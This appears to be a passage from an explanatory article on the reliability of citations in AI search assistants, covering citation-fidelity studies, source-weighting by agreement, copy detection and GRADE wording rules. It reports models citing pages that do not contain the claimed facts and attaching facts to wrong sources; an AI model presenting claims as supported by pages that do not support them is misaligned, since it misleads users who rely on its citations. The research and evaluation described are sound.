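All 11 commercial models had working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but their results on the third check ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who opens a link and sees the right topic has therefore learned little about whether the page supports the sentence. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. The three open-weight models produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

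When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the stated facts fell from 79% to 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The links stayed live and relevant. The researchers think the models become overloaded and attach facts to the wrong pages. An assistant that responds to weak evidence by searching further may therefore find a better source but cite it for something that came from another page.

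Part of the low score may come from how the test assigns sentences to links. When a link appears at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every preceding sentence without its own link. An answer with three sentences of background followed by one cited fact can therefore fail three times, even if the link was meant only for the fact. But a reader might also assume the link covers the background.

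### When the source is the wrong kind

A citation can pass all three checks and still be poor, for example if a supplement company's blog supports a medical claim word for word. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use the title of their paper, *Verified Misguidance*, as a term for citations that are real and accessible but mislead in one of three ways. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten models and analysed 761,495 citations.

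An alignment failure occurs when the page's purpose conflicts with what the user wants, as when a sales page answers a factual question. A suitability failure occurs when the type of publisher is wrong for the subject. The researchers score each combination of subject and publisher in advance. A personal blog gets 1 out of 5 for medicine but 4 for everyday matters such as cooking, and a forum gets 1 for medicine but 5 for programming, where other programmers test the answers. Unlike SourceBench's fixed domain scores, these scores can rate a source as good for one question and bad for another, as John Venn recommended for witnesses.

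A fidelity failure is a lack of support. An LLM judge places each citation on a five-level scale:

| Level | How the sentence relates to the page | Share of citations | Counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | The page makes a less certain or narrower claim | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The page concludes the opposite | 1.1% | No |
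| Misattributed | The page has related content from a different context | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated | The page doesn't contain the claim at all | 24.5% | Yes |

The reported failure rate of 30.6% excludes amplified and contradicted citations. Seo and colleagues leave them out because the page at least discusses the claim, so a reader who checks can discover the difference. But for someone who relies on the answer, a contradicted claim is worse than one the page never mentions. Amplification also matters because it includes dropping the "may" from a cautious finding. Counting both as failures raises the rate to 38.8%.

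Suitability failures affected 27.1% of citations and alignment failures 5.1%. Only 0.42% of citations failed on suitability, alignment and fidelity together, exactly the share expected if the three faults occurred independently. By the published figures, about 47% of citations had none of these faults. Testing for fidelity alone would therefore miss about two-fifths of the citations with at least one fault.

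Unsuitable sources made up 38.3% of citations on medicine, law and finance, compared with 21.1% on other subjects. Some of that gap is due to the scoring table, which sets a higher standard for those three subjects. Under this standard, even the best available source can fail. For example, a drug manufacturer's recall notice scores 2 and fails because it is a company page about medicine, even though the manufacturer is the one recalling the drug.

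### A trade-off that may be partly an artefact

Seo and colleagues' main finding is that models with more faithful citations tend to choose less suitable sources. GPT-5 had a suitability failure rate of 8.0% and a fidelity failure rate of 42.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rates were 30.1% for suitability and 12.3% for fidelity. Company websites made up about a fifth of every model's citations, so the difference in suitability came mainly from how often each model cited official sites rather than blogs.

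The fidelity figures for Claude may be too good. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took the last two sentences before each link as the text that cites the page. For Anthropic's models, they used a field called "cited_text", which Anthropic's documentation for its web search tool describes as up to 150 characters of the cited page, not of Claude's answer. If the field did contain text from the page, the judge was often comparing a page with a quotation from that same page. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation, since the sentence attributed to Claude Haiku, about exercising after giving blood, is almost identical to a sentence on the fitness blog it cites.

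Onweller and colleagues tested the sentences in Claude's reports, and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored much higher than GPT-5 Mini (69% against 39%). So Claude's advantage is probably real but smaller than Seo and colleagues' figures suggest. Some trade-off between source suitability and fidelity also remains when the two Claude models are excluded, mainly because OpenAI's models chose the most suitable sources and had some of the worst fidelity scores.

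The paper also reports that providers account for 88% to 96% of the variance between models in citation quality. This suggests that two models from one company tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, which could come from a shared search system or shared training. Most of the variation between individual citations has other causes.

Another example in the paper shows a limit of the fidelity judge. Asked about the share of people with no significant illness from Covid-19, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of infected people did not die, and cited an archived page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The judge labelled this fabricated because the page doesn't contain the figure. But the page does estimate 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which gives a death rate of 0.63% and a survival rate of about 99.4%. GPT-5 should have described the figure as its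 own calculation from CDC estimates, so that readers would know to check the division rather than look for the figure on the page.

### What human testers noticed at Anthropic

Anthropic's Research feature has a lead agent that plans the work and other agents that search in parallel. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms over better sources that ranked lower in search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Content farms are websites that mass-produce articles to attract search traffic. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts helped resolve the problem, though the company doesn't say how much.

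Anthropic uses the episode to explain why it still needs people to test its agents. It also used an LLM judge to grade reports on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. For source quality, the judge checked whether the agents used primary sources rather than weaker secondary ones. A criterion like that can miss a consistent preference for content farms, because each report may look acceptable by itself when its cited pages are on topic and support the text. Someone who knows the subject and reads many reports notices which sources never appear.

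Personal blogs were among the better sources in this case, but Seo and colleagues' table gives them a failing score in most technical subjects. A blog by the engineer who designed a system may be the best account of it. A judge that classifies pages by type would need to check who wrote the blog and what they had observed before rejecting it.

### A curated collection or the open web

The University of Iceland runs a publicly funded service that answers questions about the European Union. Before a referendum planned for 29 August 2026 on resuming membership talks, researchers tested two ways for Google's Gemini to write the answers. In one, it used about 670 articles that experts wrote for the service between 2011 and 2013. In the other, it searched the open web and was told to prefer authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. *Curated retrieval versus open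 web search in public AI information services* reports the results for 287 questions generated to cover the public debate. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

| | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
| Reviews in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
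| Reviews in which it was publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| The same, counting only answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The 6% and 35% don't measure the same thing. Experts had already vetted the curated articles, so reviewers could flag them only as outdated. Reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and 87 of their 110 flags were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, they most often complained that a page was partisan, was an opinion piece, or reported something second-hand when the original was available.

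The 35% figure also makes the individual sources look worse than they were. Web answers cited an average of 5.8 sources, and reviewers flagged about one source in ten. Most flags were also each the judgement of only one reviewer. Only six answers in the study had flags from two reviewers, which is too few to show how often reviewers would agree.

The curated collection left about half the questions unanswered. Of the 179 questions that reviewers assessed in both versions, the web version alone answered 82 and the curated version alone answered eight. Articles from 2013 couldn't explain a debate in 2026. But in 87% of the reviews that marked a curated answer as not addressing the question, the answer stated that the collection lacked the information. On a contested political question, abstaining in this way is usually better than confidently summarizing an opinion column.

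When the collection did cover a question, reviewers were more likely to consider the answer publishable, as the last row of the table shows. This comparison somewhat favours the collection because it leaves out the questions the collection did not cover.

In a separate experiment, adding a list of trusted sites to the prompt had little effect, raising those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. Anthropic reports better results from guidance on how to judge a source, but it didn't publish a comparable measurement. A developer who needs every citation to come from approved sites has to restrict the search to those sites.

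The experiment also showed how much a small technical change can affect an audit's results. None of the 287 web answers in the main study cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. When the researchers repeated the questions a few days later and had the same model return its citations as a structured list, it cited RÚV 50 times, with or without the list of trusted sites. An audit of one version of an assistant may therefore not apply to another version, even if both use the same model.

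Restricting a service to approved sources has a political cost as well, because whoever maintains the list decides what the public can learn from it. The researchers are wary of giving a public body that power. They suggest letting the web version fall back on the service's own articles, which reviewers sometimes found to be better than the pages it had cited. An assistant could also search the collection first and turn to the web only if it finds nothing, with a sentence to mark the change:

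> The service's archive has no article on this proposal. A fishing association that opposes EU membership says on its website that the proposal would reduce Iceland's quotas. I found no official estimate.

This keeps most of the web's coverage and shows readers when they have left the vetted material. But the search may stop at an article that seems good enough and is wrong because it is out of date, so each article needs a last-reviewed date.

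### Judges that reward polish

Most of the features that raise a page's SourceBench score are easy to fake: a named author with a biography, a sober tone, a recent date, references and a tidy layout. The bixonimania preprint had several of these, including a reference list that cited its own invented disease. On average, better pages are probably more likely to have these features, since they take effort to provide. But language models have greatly reduced that effort, and anyone who wants a page to score well can read the criteria.

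The best protection is to have the judge read the whole page, which would have exposed the bixonimania trial. Jin and colleagues found that giving the judge summaries or extracts made its scores significantly less accurate. In Onweller and colleagues' study, the relevance judge received at most 5,000 characters (around 800 words) of each page. That is usually enough to identify the topic, but checking a specific fact requires the rest of the page.

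The Icelandic reviewers' grades show that good writing is no better a guide to source quality. The reviewers found that 73% of web answers with a flagged source read well, compared with 83% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. But they rated 47% of the answers with a flagged source publishable overall, compared with 81% of the others. An automated test that grades only the writing would miss much of the problem.

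### Errors that the judge shares with the writer

A judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the answer. Suppose the model writes 1,000 cited sentences and 100 of them lack support. If the judge misses a fifth of those 100 at random, 20 get through. But if the judge misreads the page in the same way as the model in half of the 100 cases, it misses all 50 of those and a fifth of the rest, so 60 get through.

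A routine comparison with human graders might not reveal the problem. The first judge agrees with accurate humans on 98% of the sentences and the second on 94%, and most developers would be happy with either. The useful figure is the share of unsupported sentences each judge catches, which is 80% for the first and 40% for the second.

Seo and colleagues used one judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for everything. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.5% of a sample of 200 fidelity judgements. It didn't obviously favour OpenAI's own models, which got some of the worst fidelity scores. But it may still misread sources in the same way as the models it judged. Checking for that would require people to look specifically at citations that the judge had passed.

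A developer can reduce the risk by using a judge from a different company or one built only for this task. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that small dedicated checkers match large judges at deciding whether a source supports a claim, at a fraction of the cost. Such a checker could examine every sentence before the user sees it. It can't detect errors in the source itself, so it would pass an accurate quotation from the magazine's false recall article.

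The reported rate of unsupported citations also depends on the judge, and judges disagree, according to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026). Even a good judge can distort the rate considerably. If 5% of an assistant's citations lack support, a judge that is right 90% of the time about both good and bad citations will reject 14% of them (0.9 × 5% plus 0.1 × 95%). Onweller and colleagues' failure rates and Seo and colleagues' 30.6% are therefore not directly comparable, and neither is an exact measure of how often chatbots misreport their sources.

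### Pages the judge cannot open

Many websites block automated visitors or require payment, and Onweller and colleagues' first check gives such a page the same zero as a dead link. But a subscriber to a medical journal, for example, could open the page and confirm the claim. Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search* notes that chatbots sometimes cite material behind paywalls.

Seo and colleagues instead left out the pages they couldn't retrieve, which accounted for 36.8% of all citations. They describe their failure rates as minimums, because forums and blogs were especially likely to block retrieval. But about a quarter of the missing citations were to PDFs and office documents, many of them official reports and research papers, and leaving those out makes the assistants' sources look worse. The effect on the fidelity rate is also unclear. After the researchers also removed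 fragments of code and other unusable text, about 60% of the original 1.27 million citations remained. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 18%, if every excluded citation was faithful, to 58%, if none was.

Some cited pages can no longer be opened by anyone. GPT-5 cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that had shut down in June 2025, months before the test. The assessment was an excellent source, but readers could not use the link to check the claim. An assistant can test its links before it answers and look for an archived copy of any that fail.

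An assistant that can't open a page shouldn't cite it as though it had read it. Maarten de Rijke, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Communications of the ACM that models often write the text first and look for evidence afterwards. A title and a short extract from the search results can then look like enough support for a sentence the model has already written. If the assistant has only the extract, it can write: "The summary of a 2024 trial reports fewer infections, but I could not open the full paper to check the size of the effect."

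## Estimating reliability from agreement between sources

Domain ratings and page scores both need a judge, whether a journalist, a volunteer editor or a language model. Another approach compares the sources with each other. A source that usually gives the same answers as most others is probably reliable, and one that often differs probably isn't. This needs no human ratings, so it can cover websites that no rater has heard of. Its main weakness is that sources can seem reliable just by copying each other.

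### How Reliability-Aware RAG works

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply the idea to search-based answers. Their method, Reliability-Aware RAG, scores the sources before anyone uses the assistant. It starts with test questions based on statements in the sources' own documents. A document that blames 5G networks for Covid-19, for example, leads to the question "What causes COVID-19?" Nobody has to supply the right answers. The procedure has six steps:

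1. A language model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. If they contain nothing relevant, it should reply "I don't know".
2. A checking program replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know".
3. Another program groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018".
4. The sources vote on each question. They all start with a weight of 1, so the first round is an ordinary majority vote.
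5. Each source gets a reliability score, w, which is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Replies of "I don't know" don't count.
6. The score determines the source's weight in the next vote, and steps 4 and 5 repeat until the weights settle.

The voting rule and the weight are:

winning answer = the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight

v = N × w − 1

Here v is a source's weight and N is the number of sources. Suppose two of five sources have a score of 0.9, so each gets a weight of 5 × 0.9 − 1, or 3.5. The other three have a score of 0.3 and a weight of 0.5 each. If the two give one answer and the three give another, the answer from the two prevails because its total weight is 7, compared with 1.5 for the other.

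The method extends a voting system from Li and Yu's *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014). In crowdsourcing, many people label images, and nobody knows in advance who is careful. The formula gives no weight to a source that is right 1/N of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among N answers. Labelling tasks have a fixed number of possible answers, but open questions don't, so Hwang and colleagues use the number of sources as N. With N at 5, a source that scores 0.9 has seven times the weight of one that scores 0.3. With N at 1,000, it has about three times the weight, so fewer weak sources are needed to outvote it. The researchers note that N can be capped.

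For each question, the system starts with the highest-scoring source and works down the list until it has four with relevant information, then takes a vote among only those four. In a test with 1,000 simulated sources, this reduced the text the model had to process by 99.1%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The check in step 2 matters because a model can answer from memory. When Hwang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B irrelevant documents for a set of trivia questions, it still gave the right answer 26% of the time. The check reduced this to 4%. Without it, irrelevant sources would have received credit for answers the model gave from memory.

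### Tests with unreliable sources

The researchers built most of their tests from three existing collections of questions. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase Wikipedia passages that contained the right answer, and write documents for nine wrong answers to each question. Every simulated source covered about 60% of the questions. In the hardest setting, seven of the nine sources were right 10% of the time and the other two 90%. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy in that setting.

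| Question collection | No sources | Majority vote | Reliability-Aware RAG | Vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.3% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 47.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| HotpotQA | 32.3% | 38.2% | 55.7% | 55.6% |

The method did almost as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities. On TriviaQA, a simple majority vote did worse than the model did with no sources. Accuracy could not get close to 100%, partly because the two reliable sources between them left about 16% of the questions uncovered. When only one of the nine sources was unreliable, weighting the votes made no useful difference (73.7% on Natural Questions, compared with 74.0% for a majority vote).

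Two good sources could outweigh seven bad ones because the bad ones seldom agreed. Each bad source picked one of the nine wrong answers at random. Two bad sources that both answered a question gave the same answer about 10% of the time, compared with about 81% for the two good ones. Hwang and colleagues call this setting adversarial, but real propagandists would all give the same wrong answer. The experiment shows that the method can handle sources that are often wrong, but it doesn't test sources that copy each other or cooperate.

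The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini used Google News results to answer a yes-or-no question, and the system compared the answers across outlets.

| Source | Claims | Actually true | Estimated true | Correct verdicts | Correct if every claim got the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% | 83.5% |
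| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| X account | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The results for the politicians are impressive but probably make the method look better than it is. The claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website that had already ruled on them, so the news searches may have found its verdicts. The X account's posts were from the first 13 days of January 2025, and fewer outlets had covered them. For these posts, the method was only about six percentage points better than calling every post true.

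The paper also reports a correlation of 0.991 between the X account's estimated and true reliability when the researchers varied the mix of true and false posts. This doesn't show that the method can tell true posts from false ones well. A method that accepted 60% of true posts and 50% of false ones would barely distinguish them, but its estimate would still rise in a straight line as the share of true posts increased, so the correlation would be perfect apart from sampling noise.

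### When copies win the first vote

Suppose the three weak sources in the five-source example copy each other, so they always give the same answer. They are right 30% of the time. The two good sources work independently, and each is right 90% of the time. Nobody knows this yet, so every source starts with a weight of 1.

In the first round, the three copies cast three of the five votes on every question, so their answer always wins and each copy matches it 100% of the time. A good source matches the winning answer only when both it and the copies are right, which happens 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3), ignoring the rare cases where it and the copies give the same wrong answer.

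| | True accuracy | Score after the first vote | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independent source | 90% | 27% | 0.35 |
| Each copy | 30% | 100% | 4 |

In the second round, the copies outvote the good sources by 12 to 0.7. The scores do not change, so the procedure stops. The system then treats its worst sources as perfect and gives the wrong answer 70% of the time. More test questions would not help, because the copies would outvote the good sources on those too.

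If the three weak sources made their mistakes independently, all three would give the same wrong answer, out of nine possible ones, on only about 0.4% of questions.

Copying is common in the news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. They consider this a minimum, since many of the matching articles were outside their sample. In the 150 matched pairs they examined, most of the genuine copies were news agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated material. Such copies are legitimate, but a vote that counts each outlet separately can count the same agency mistake dozens of times.

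### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Database researchers were working on this problem, which they call truth discovery, long before chatbots. The aim is to find the correct values when many sources disagree and nobody knows which are reliable. *TruthFinder*, an algorithm from 2008, used the same circular reasoning as Reliability-Aware RAG. As *Enhanced Trustworthy and High-Quality Information Retrieval System for Web Search Engines* (2009) summarises it, a website is trustworthy if it provides many true facts, and a fact is likely to be true if many trustworthy websites provide it.

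Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, show how copying can make such a method fail. In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first is right about all five, the second about three and the third about two. The fourth and fifth copy the third, and the fifth adds another mistake. A majority vote among the sources gets three of the five employers wrong.

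Their solution is to look for shared mistakes. Two accurate sources will often agree because there is only one right answer, but independent sources seldom make the same mistake. Suppose that two sources are each right 80% of the time, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. Their formulas then give these probabilities:

| What the two sources do | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
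|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Give the same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Give different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

A single shared mistake is therefore much better evidence of copying than several shared truths. An assistant could explain such a discovery to the user:

> The manufacturer and a consumer group both say the recall covers car seats made up to June. Three parenting sites say January, but all three misprint the model number in the same way, so they probably took the story from one source.

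This method requires knowing which answers are wrong. The scores from the locked-in vote give the copies an accuracy of 100%, and two perfect sources would agree on everything anyway, so the likelihood ratio for copying would be exactly 1 and the method would detect no copying. Truth-discovery systems therefore alternate between detecting copies and estimating the truth. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the approach also fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then have few mistakes in common. It also lists indirect copying as a difficulty, for example when several websites take their facts from a source that isn't in the data.

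### Starting from known facts

Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried truth discovery on a much larger scale in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, using 2.8 billion simple statements that software had extracted from web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Their system estimated which statements were true and how accurate each website was. It separately allowed for mistakes by the extraction software, because otherwise a careful website could get a low score when the software misread it. The system scored 119 million pages.

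The researchers checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure of how many pages link to a page and how important those pages are. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Agreement between sources can identify accurate but obscure websites that a popularity ranking would miss.

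The experiment also suggests a remedy for lock-in. When every website started with the same accuracy, the typical gap between the probability the system gave a statement and how often such statements were true was about 20 percentage points. The gap fell to 6 points when each website's starting accuracy was based on how well its statements matched Freebase, a large database of facts. Some of this improvement may have come about because the test also used Freebase.

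In the five-source example, a developer could check 20 answers by hand before the first vote. The good sources would get about 18 right and the copies about 6, which would produce the weights of 3.5 and 0.5 and let the good sources outvote the copies. This requires human help, but checking 20 answers costs far less than hiring a team of raters. The checked questions should resemble the ones users will ask, since a website that correctly names the capital of France may still be wrong about recalls. Twelve of the 100 high-scoring websites failed the researchers' check because most of the statements were trivial, such as listing Hindi as the language of Hindi films, and a hoaxer could earn a good score in the same way.

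*Knowledge-Based Trust* did not include copy detection. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet managed to extend it to billions of web sources.

### Removing copies before the vote

Generative AI has made copies harder to recognise. Metales and colleagues found that a program that compares wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a study of how AI agents can multiply reports without adding evidence, a program for removing duplicates responded strongly to how the reports were written but hardly at all to whether they had the same origin.

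Metales and colleagues therefore compared names, dates, numbers and quotations. An independent reporter usually adds new ones, for example by naming or quoting another witness, while a rewrite mostly repeats those in the original. If fewer than 40% of these details in the later article were new, the program treated it as a copy. This rule caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of the ordinary cases where two journalists had worked from the same agency story or press release, because each had added their own details.

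The researchers then inserted true and false claims into about 15,000 real news articles. They gave the small model phi4 either every report or only the earliest from each group of copies, and asked it which claims to accept.

| How the false claim spreads | Accepted with every report | Accepted with one report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| AI rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
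| Separate outlets that agree on a lie | 62% | 61% |

Removing copies reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by only about two percentage points. The 9% for reprints is too favorable, because the researchers had used much the same program to find the reprints in the first place. Comparing texts cannot solve the problem in the last row, because outlets that agree in advance to publish the same lie can each write a completely original article about it.

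Treating every related report as worthless would also be a mistake. Two articles based on one press conference may contain separate checks. For numerical estimates with equally large, normally distributed errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a formula for how many independent sources a group is worth:

equivalent number of independent sources = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

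Here k is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a million are worth slightly less than two.

Shao and colleagues calculated similar values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. If the correlation between reports from one source is 0.3, a second matching report is worth about half an independent one, and a third matching report is worth less than a fifth of one. They then tested whether telling language models to count each source only once improves their answers. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities when the prompt stated how the reports were related. When reports from the same source had independent errors, the instruction moved both models' answers about 21 percentage points away from the correct value.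 It also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in that case, but more accurate when the reports were exact copies.

In a follow-up, the researchers described the relationship between the reports only in words. Opus's near-exact answers fell from all 998 to 319, and Sol's fell to 435. Some loss was unavoidable without the numbers, which real web pages don't provide either.

In medical research, trial registration numbers are a better clue than wording to whether two reports describe the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a test with two reports of the ProMISe trial, which share a number, and one report of ARISE, a separate trial of the same sepsis treatment. An assistant could use such numbers to group the reports by trial before counting them. But as the paper's title indicates, a model that recognises that two reports describe one trial may still weigh them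 incorrectly.

### Claims that few sources mention

Agreement is most useful when many sources answer the same question. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models and older voting methods on data of this kind, including departure and arrival times from 38 sources for more than 1,200 flights. There are not that many sources on a new disease, a local candidate or the pay of a small company's directors.

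When only one source answers a question, its answer wins the vote, and the published formula for Reliability-Aware RAG credits the source for agreeing with that answer. A website that covers only subjects no other source mentions could therefore get a perfect score. This effect could hardly show up in Hwang and colleagues' main benchmark, which has nine sources that each cover 60% of the questions. When a source answers there, it is the only one to do so less than 0.1% of the time.

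Like most domain ratings, the score doesn't vary by subject, so it could also have helped Thomas Germain's hot-dog page. His website may well be accurate about everything else, and a good score on those subjects would have given his invented contest more weight.

A specialist who corrects a common mistake disagrees with most sources and so loses credit for every correction. The specialist's score recovers only if the other websites later correct their pages and someone runs the procedure again. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialist topics have too few sources for cross-checking. They also warn that a hacker could take over a reliable account and use it to spread falsehoods, which would seem more credible because of the account's old score.

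Updating reliability scores more often would help with hacked accounts. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates its scores after every query. But the system chooses sources in proportion to how useful they have been so far, so a good source that starts poorly may get few chances to recover.

### Why a winning vote is not a probability

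The wide margin of the 7-to-1.5 vote in the five-source example doesn't determine how confident the assistant should be. Suppose the question has five possible answers, all equally likely beforehand. In Dong and colleagues' *Data Fusion* model, each independent source multiplies the odds on its answer by nA / (1 − A), where A is the source's accuracy and n is the number of wrong answers, here 4. A source with 90% accuracy therefore multiplies the odds by 36, and one with 30% accuracy by about 1.7.

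If all five sources are independent, the winning answer has a 99.4% probability of being correct. If the two good sources are copies of each other, the probability falls to 82%, because the second one adds no evidence. If one good source is the only one to answer, its answer gets 100% of the vote but has a 90% probability of being correct. These figures also assume that the accuracy scores are right, which they aren't after a lock-in, and that the claim wasn't surprising to begin with. The voting formula doesn't include the prior probability.

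The language model can create false agreement between sources. Reliability-Aware RAG uses one model to read every source, so if the model misinterprets a phrase, it can produce the same wrong answer from several independent sources.

A developer can measure shared errors by testing the system on known falsehoods, as *JuryProbe* (2026) does for panels of AI judges. If three judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, all three should accept the same false claim only 0.8% of the time. If they do so 8% of the time, that is ten times the rate expected from independent errors, and the system should check claims that all three accept against outside evidence.

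The developer could also check how often answers with a similar vote were right. If 150 of 200 such answers were correct, the assistant should be about 75% confident in the next one, whatever the vote total. This works only if the next question resembles the earlier ones, so a good record on flight times wouldn't justify the same confidence in an answer about a car seat recall.

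## Rules for wording uncertain claims in medicine, intelligence work and Wikipedia

After an assistant estimates how likely a claim is to be true, it has to put that estimate into words. Medical reviewers, intelligence analysts and Wikipedia's editors have long had the same problem, and each group has written rules that tie the wording of a statement to the evidence for it.

### Four levels of certainty in medicine

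In a systematic review, researchers gather the studies on a medical question and combine their results. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use a system called GRADE to rate how reliable the combined result is. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains the system to authors at Cochrane, an international network that publishes such reviews.

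GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Each rating applies to one outcome rather than to a whole treatment. In a review of compression stockings for long flights, for example, the evidence that they prevent symptomless blood clots got a high rating. The evidence that they reduce swelling got a low one, because nobody had validated the swelling scale and the measurements were not blinded.

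Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from other studies usually starts at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health. Reviewers then look for five problems:

| Problem | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Many patients dropped out, or the people judging the results knew who had received the treatment |
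| Inconsistency | The studies' results differ widely and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The studies tested different patients, or measured something other than what matters to patients |
| Imprecision | There were few patients or few events, so the effect could be much larger or smaller than the estimate |
| Publication bias | Researchers or sponsors probably left unfavourable results unpublished |

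Each problem usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious. Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for non-randomised studies, if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than exaggerated it.

Publication bias is hard to detect because the evidence for it is missing. Schünemann and colleagues cite 14 studies of flavonoids, a group of plant compounds, for treating haemorrhoids. The studies found apparently large benefits, but they had only 1,432 patients between them, and sponsors were heavily involved in most of them. A GRADE reviewer asks how many unfavourable studies the sponsors might have withheld, whereas a method that counts votes would treat the 14 favourable ones as strong agreement. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a shorter edition of the rules, also advises suspicion when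 the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies.

### One finding at all four levels

*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) turns the ratings into a sentence template. The verb expresses the size of the effect, and a word such as "probably" expresses the certainty.

Children who take antibiotics often get diarrhoea, and some doctors give them probiotics to prevent it. In seven trials with 1,474 children under five, about 22% got diarrhoea without probiotics and 9% with them. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate because the researchers running the trials had lost track of many of the children. The table shows the template's wording for the same finding if the trials had fewer or more problems.

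| Problems with the trials | Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | Probiotics reduce diarrhoea. |
| They lost track of many children (the real case) | Moderate | Probiotics probably reduce diarrhoea. |
| They also had too few cases for a precise estimate | Low | Probiotics may reduce diarrhoea. |
| Their results also disagreed for no clear reason | Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of probiotics on diarrhoea. |

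The estimated effect is the same in every row. For older children, the actual evidence was of low certainty. In four trials, the rate of diarrhoea fell from 11.2% to 9%, but the true rate with probiotics could plausibly have been between 5.9% and 13.6%. The reviewers therefore wrote that probiotics "may" decrease diarrhoea in this group.

Authors can write "likely" instead of "probably", and "the evidence suggests that" instead of "may". For evidence in the lowest category of certainty, they can also give the direction of the effect, as in "Probiotics may reduce diarrhoea, but the evidence is very uncertain." Santesso and colleagues allow this because certainty is continuous, and some evidence in that category is nearly good enough for the next one.

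They also want authors to judge the size of an effect in absolute terms. Among 1,000 people, a treatment that cuts hip fractures by 16% prevents about three fractures a year if 20 people would otherwise have had one, and 32 if 200 would have. The first effect is small and the second moderate or large, although a headline could give 16% for both. An assistant that hedges the 16% carefully but leaves out the starting risk can still mislead the reader.

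GRADE ratings depend on the studies having taken place. The bixonimania hoax paper reported a randomised trial, so its evidence would have started at high certainty. A reviewer who skipped the methods section might have taken off one level because there were only 50 participants and another because participants rated their own eyelids. The template wording would then have been "Blue light may make eyelids pinker", which is far too strong a claim because the patients were made up.

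### What readers make of "may"

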